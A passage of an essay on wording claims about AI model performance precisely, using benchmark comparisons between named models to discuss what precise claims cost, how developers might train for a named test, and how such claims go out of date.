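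On the published evidence, a fair version of the original sentence would be "Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on all nine tests we report, and we expect the two to be closer in everyday use." Others can check the first half, and the second is openly a prediction that customers can compare with their own experience. This wording is more informative than "at the level of" for someone deciding only whether to replace Fable 5.1 with a cheaper model, because they just need to know that Opus 5.5 is no worse.

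### What precision costs

A precise claim applies to fewer cases. Buntz also describes a private test of matching audio recordings to sections of printed text from two units of language material, in which GPT-5.6 Sol "matched or beat Claude Opus 5 at every effort tier we tested". Buntz explains that the test left out Opus 5's two highest effort settings, and that the testers had developed the prompt with GPT-5.6 before giving it to Opus 5 unchanged. On one unit, Opus 5 misplaced a single section boundary, which put 14 consecutive recordings in the wrong section and lowered its score to 88.4%. With these details, readers can tell what happened and how little it proves about the two models in general.

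Most readers want to know more than that, and they will generalise for themselves if the writer doesn't. The writer can address this by stating the result in one sentence and the conclusion they draw from it in another, for example: "Sol did better on these two units. We think it is the safer choice for similar jobs with this prompt, but we don't know how it compares on other work." Readers can then accept the result even if they reject the conclusion.

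A precise claim also lets developers train for the test it names. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic released six days after Opus 5.5, scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from its predecessor's 10.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). The gain doesn't show that anyone trained for the test, because the model may be much better at such work. But if "better at programming" meant a higher score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5.5 would be a better programmer than Opus 5.5, which scored 66.4%. Yet Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for complex work that requires careful judgement and Sonnet 5.5 for well-scoped tasks such as fixing bugs.

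To make the test harder to game, a writer can announce the kind of task, the scoring rule and the margin in advance, but let an outside evaluator draw the actual tasks just before the test. The claim stays just as precise, because "200 new tasks, drawn at random from this source after the models are released" specifies how the tasks will be chosen. The writer can also name a second test of the same ability in advance, as a check. If a model gains 60 points on one test and 5 on the other, something other than the ability has probably changed, or the tests measure different things.

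Even precisely worded claims go out of date. The announcement of September 22 called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model", but by September 28 a cheaper model from the same company had a higher score on one of its main programming tests. The product page for Opus 5.5 still carries an older announcement that reads "Claude Opus 4.6 is our most capable model to date". Tests change quickly too. The system card for Fable 5.1 used version 2 of GDPval-AA and version 3.2.0 of CursorBench, a programming test. Three weeks later, the results for Opus 5.5 came from versions 2.1 and 4.0.

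Anthropic could correct that last sentence by adding a date or the words "when we released it". A date isn't enough for a claim that stays in use, such as one in a contract or a safety policy, because the reader also needs to know what happens after that date. The writer can state that the claim lapses when either model or the test changes, or name someone who has to renew it. A contract that promises "a model at least as good as the market leader" could instead name the test and require both parties to choose the rival models again every three months.
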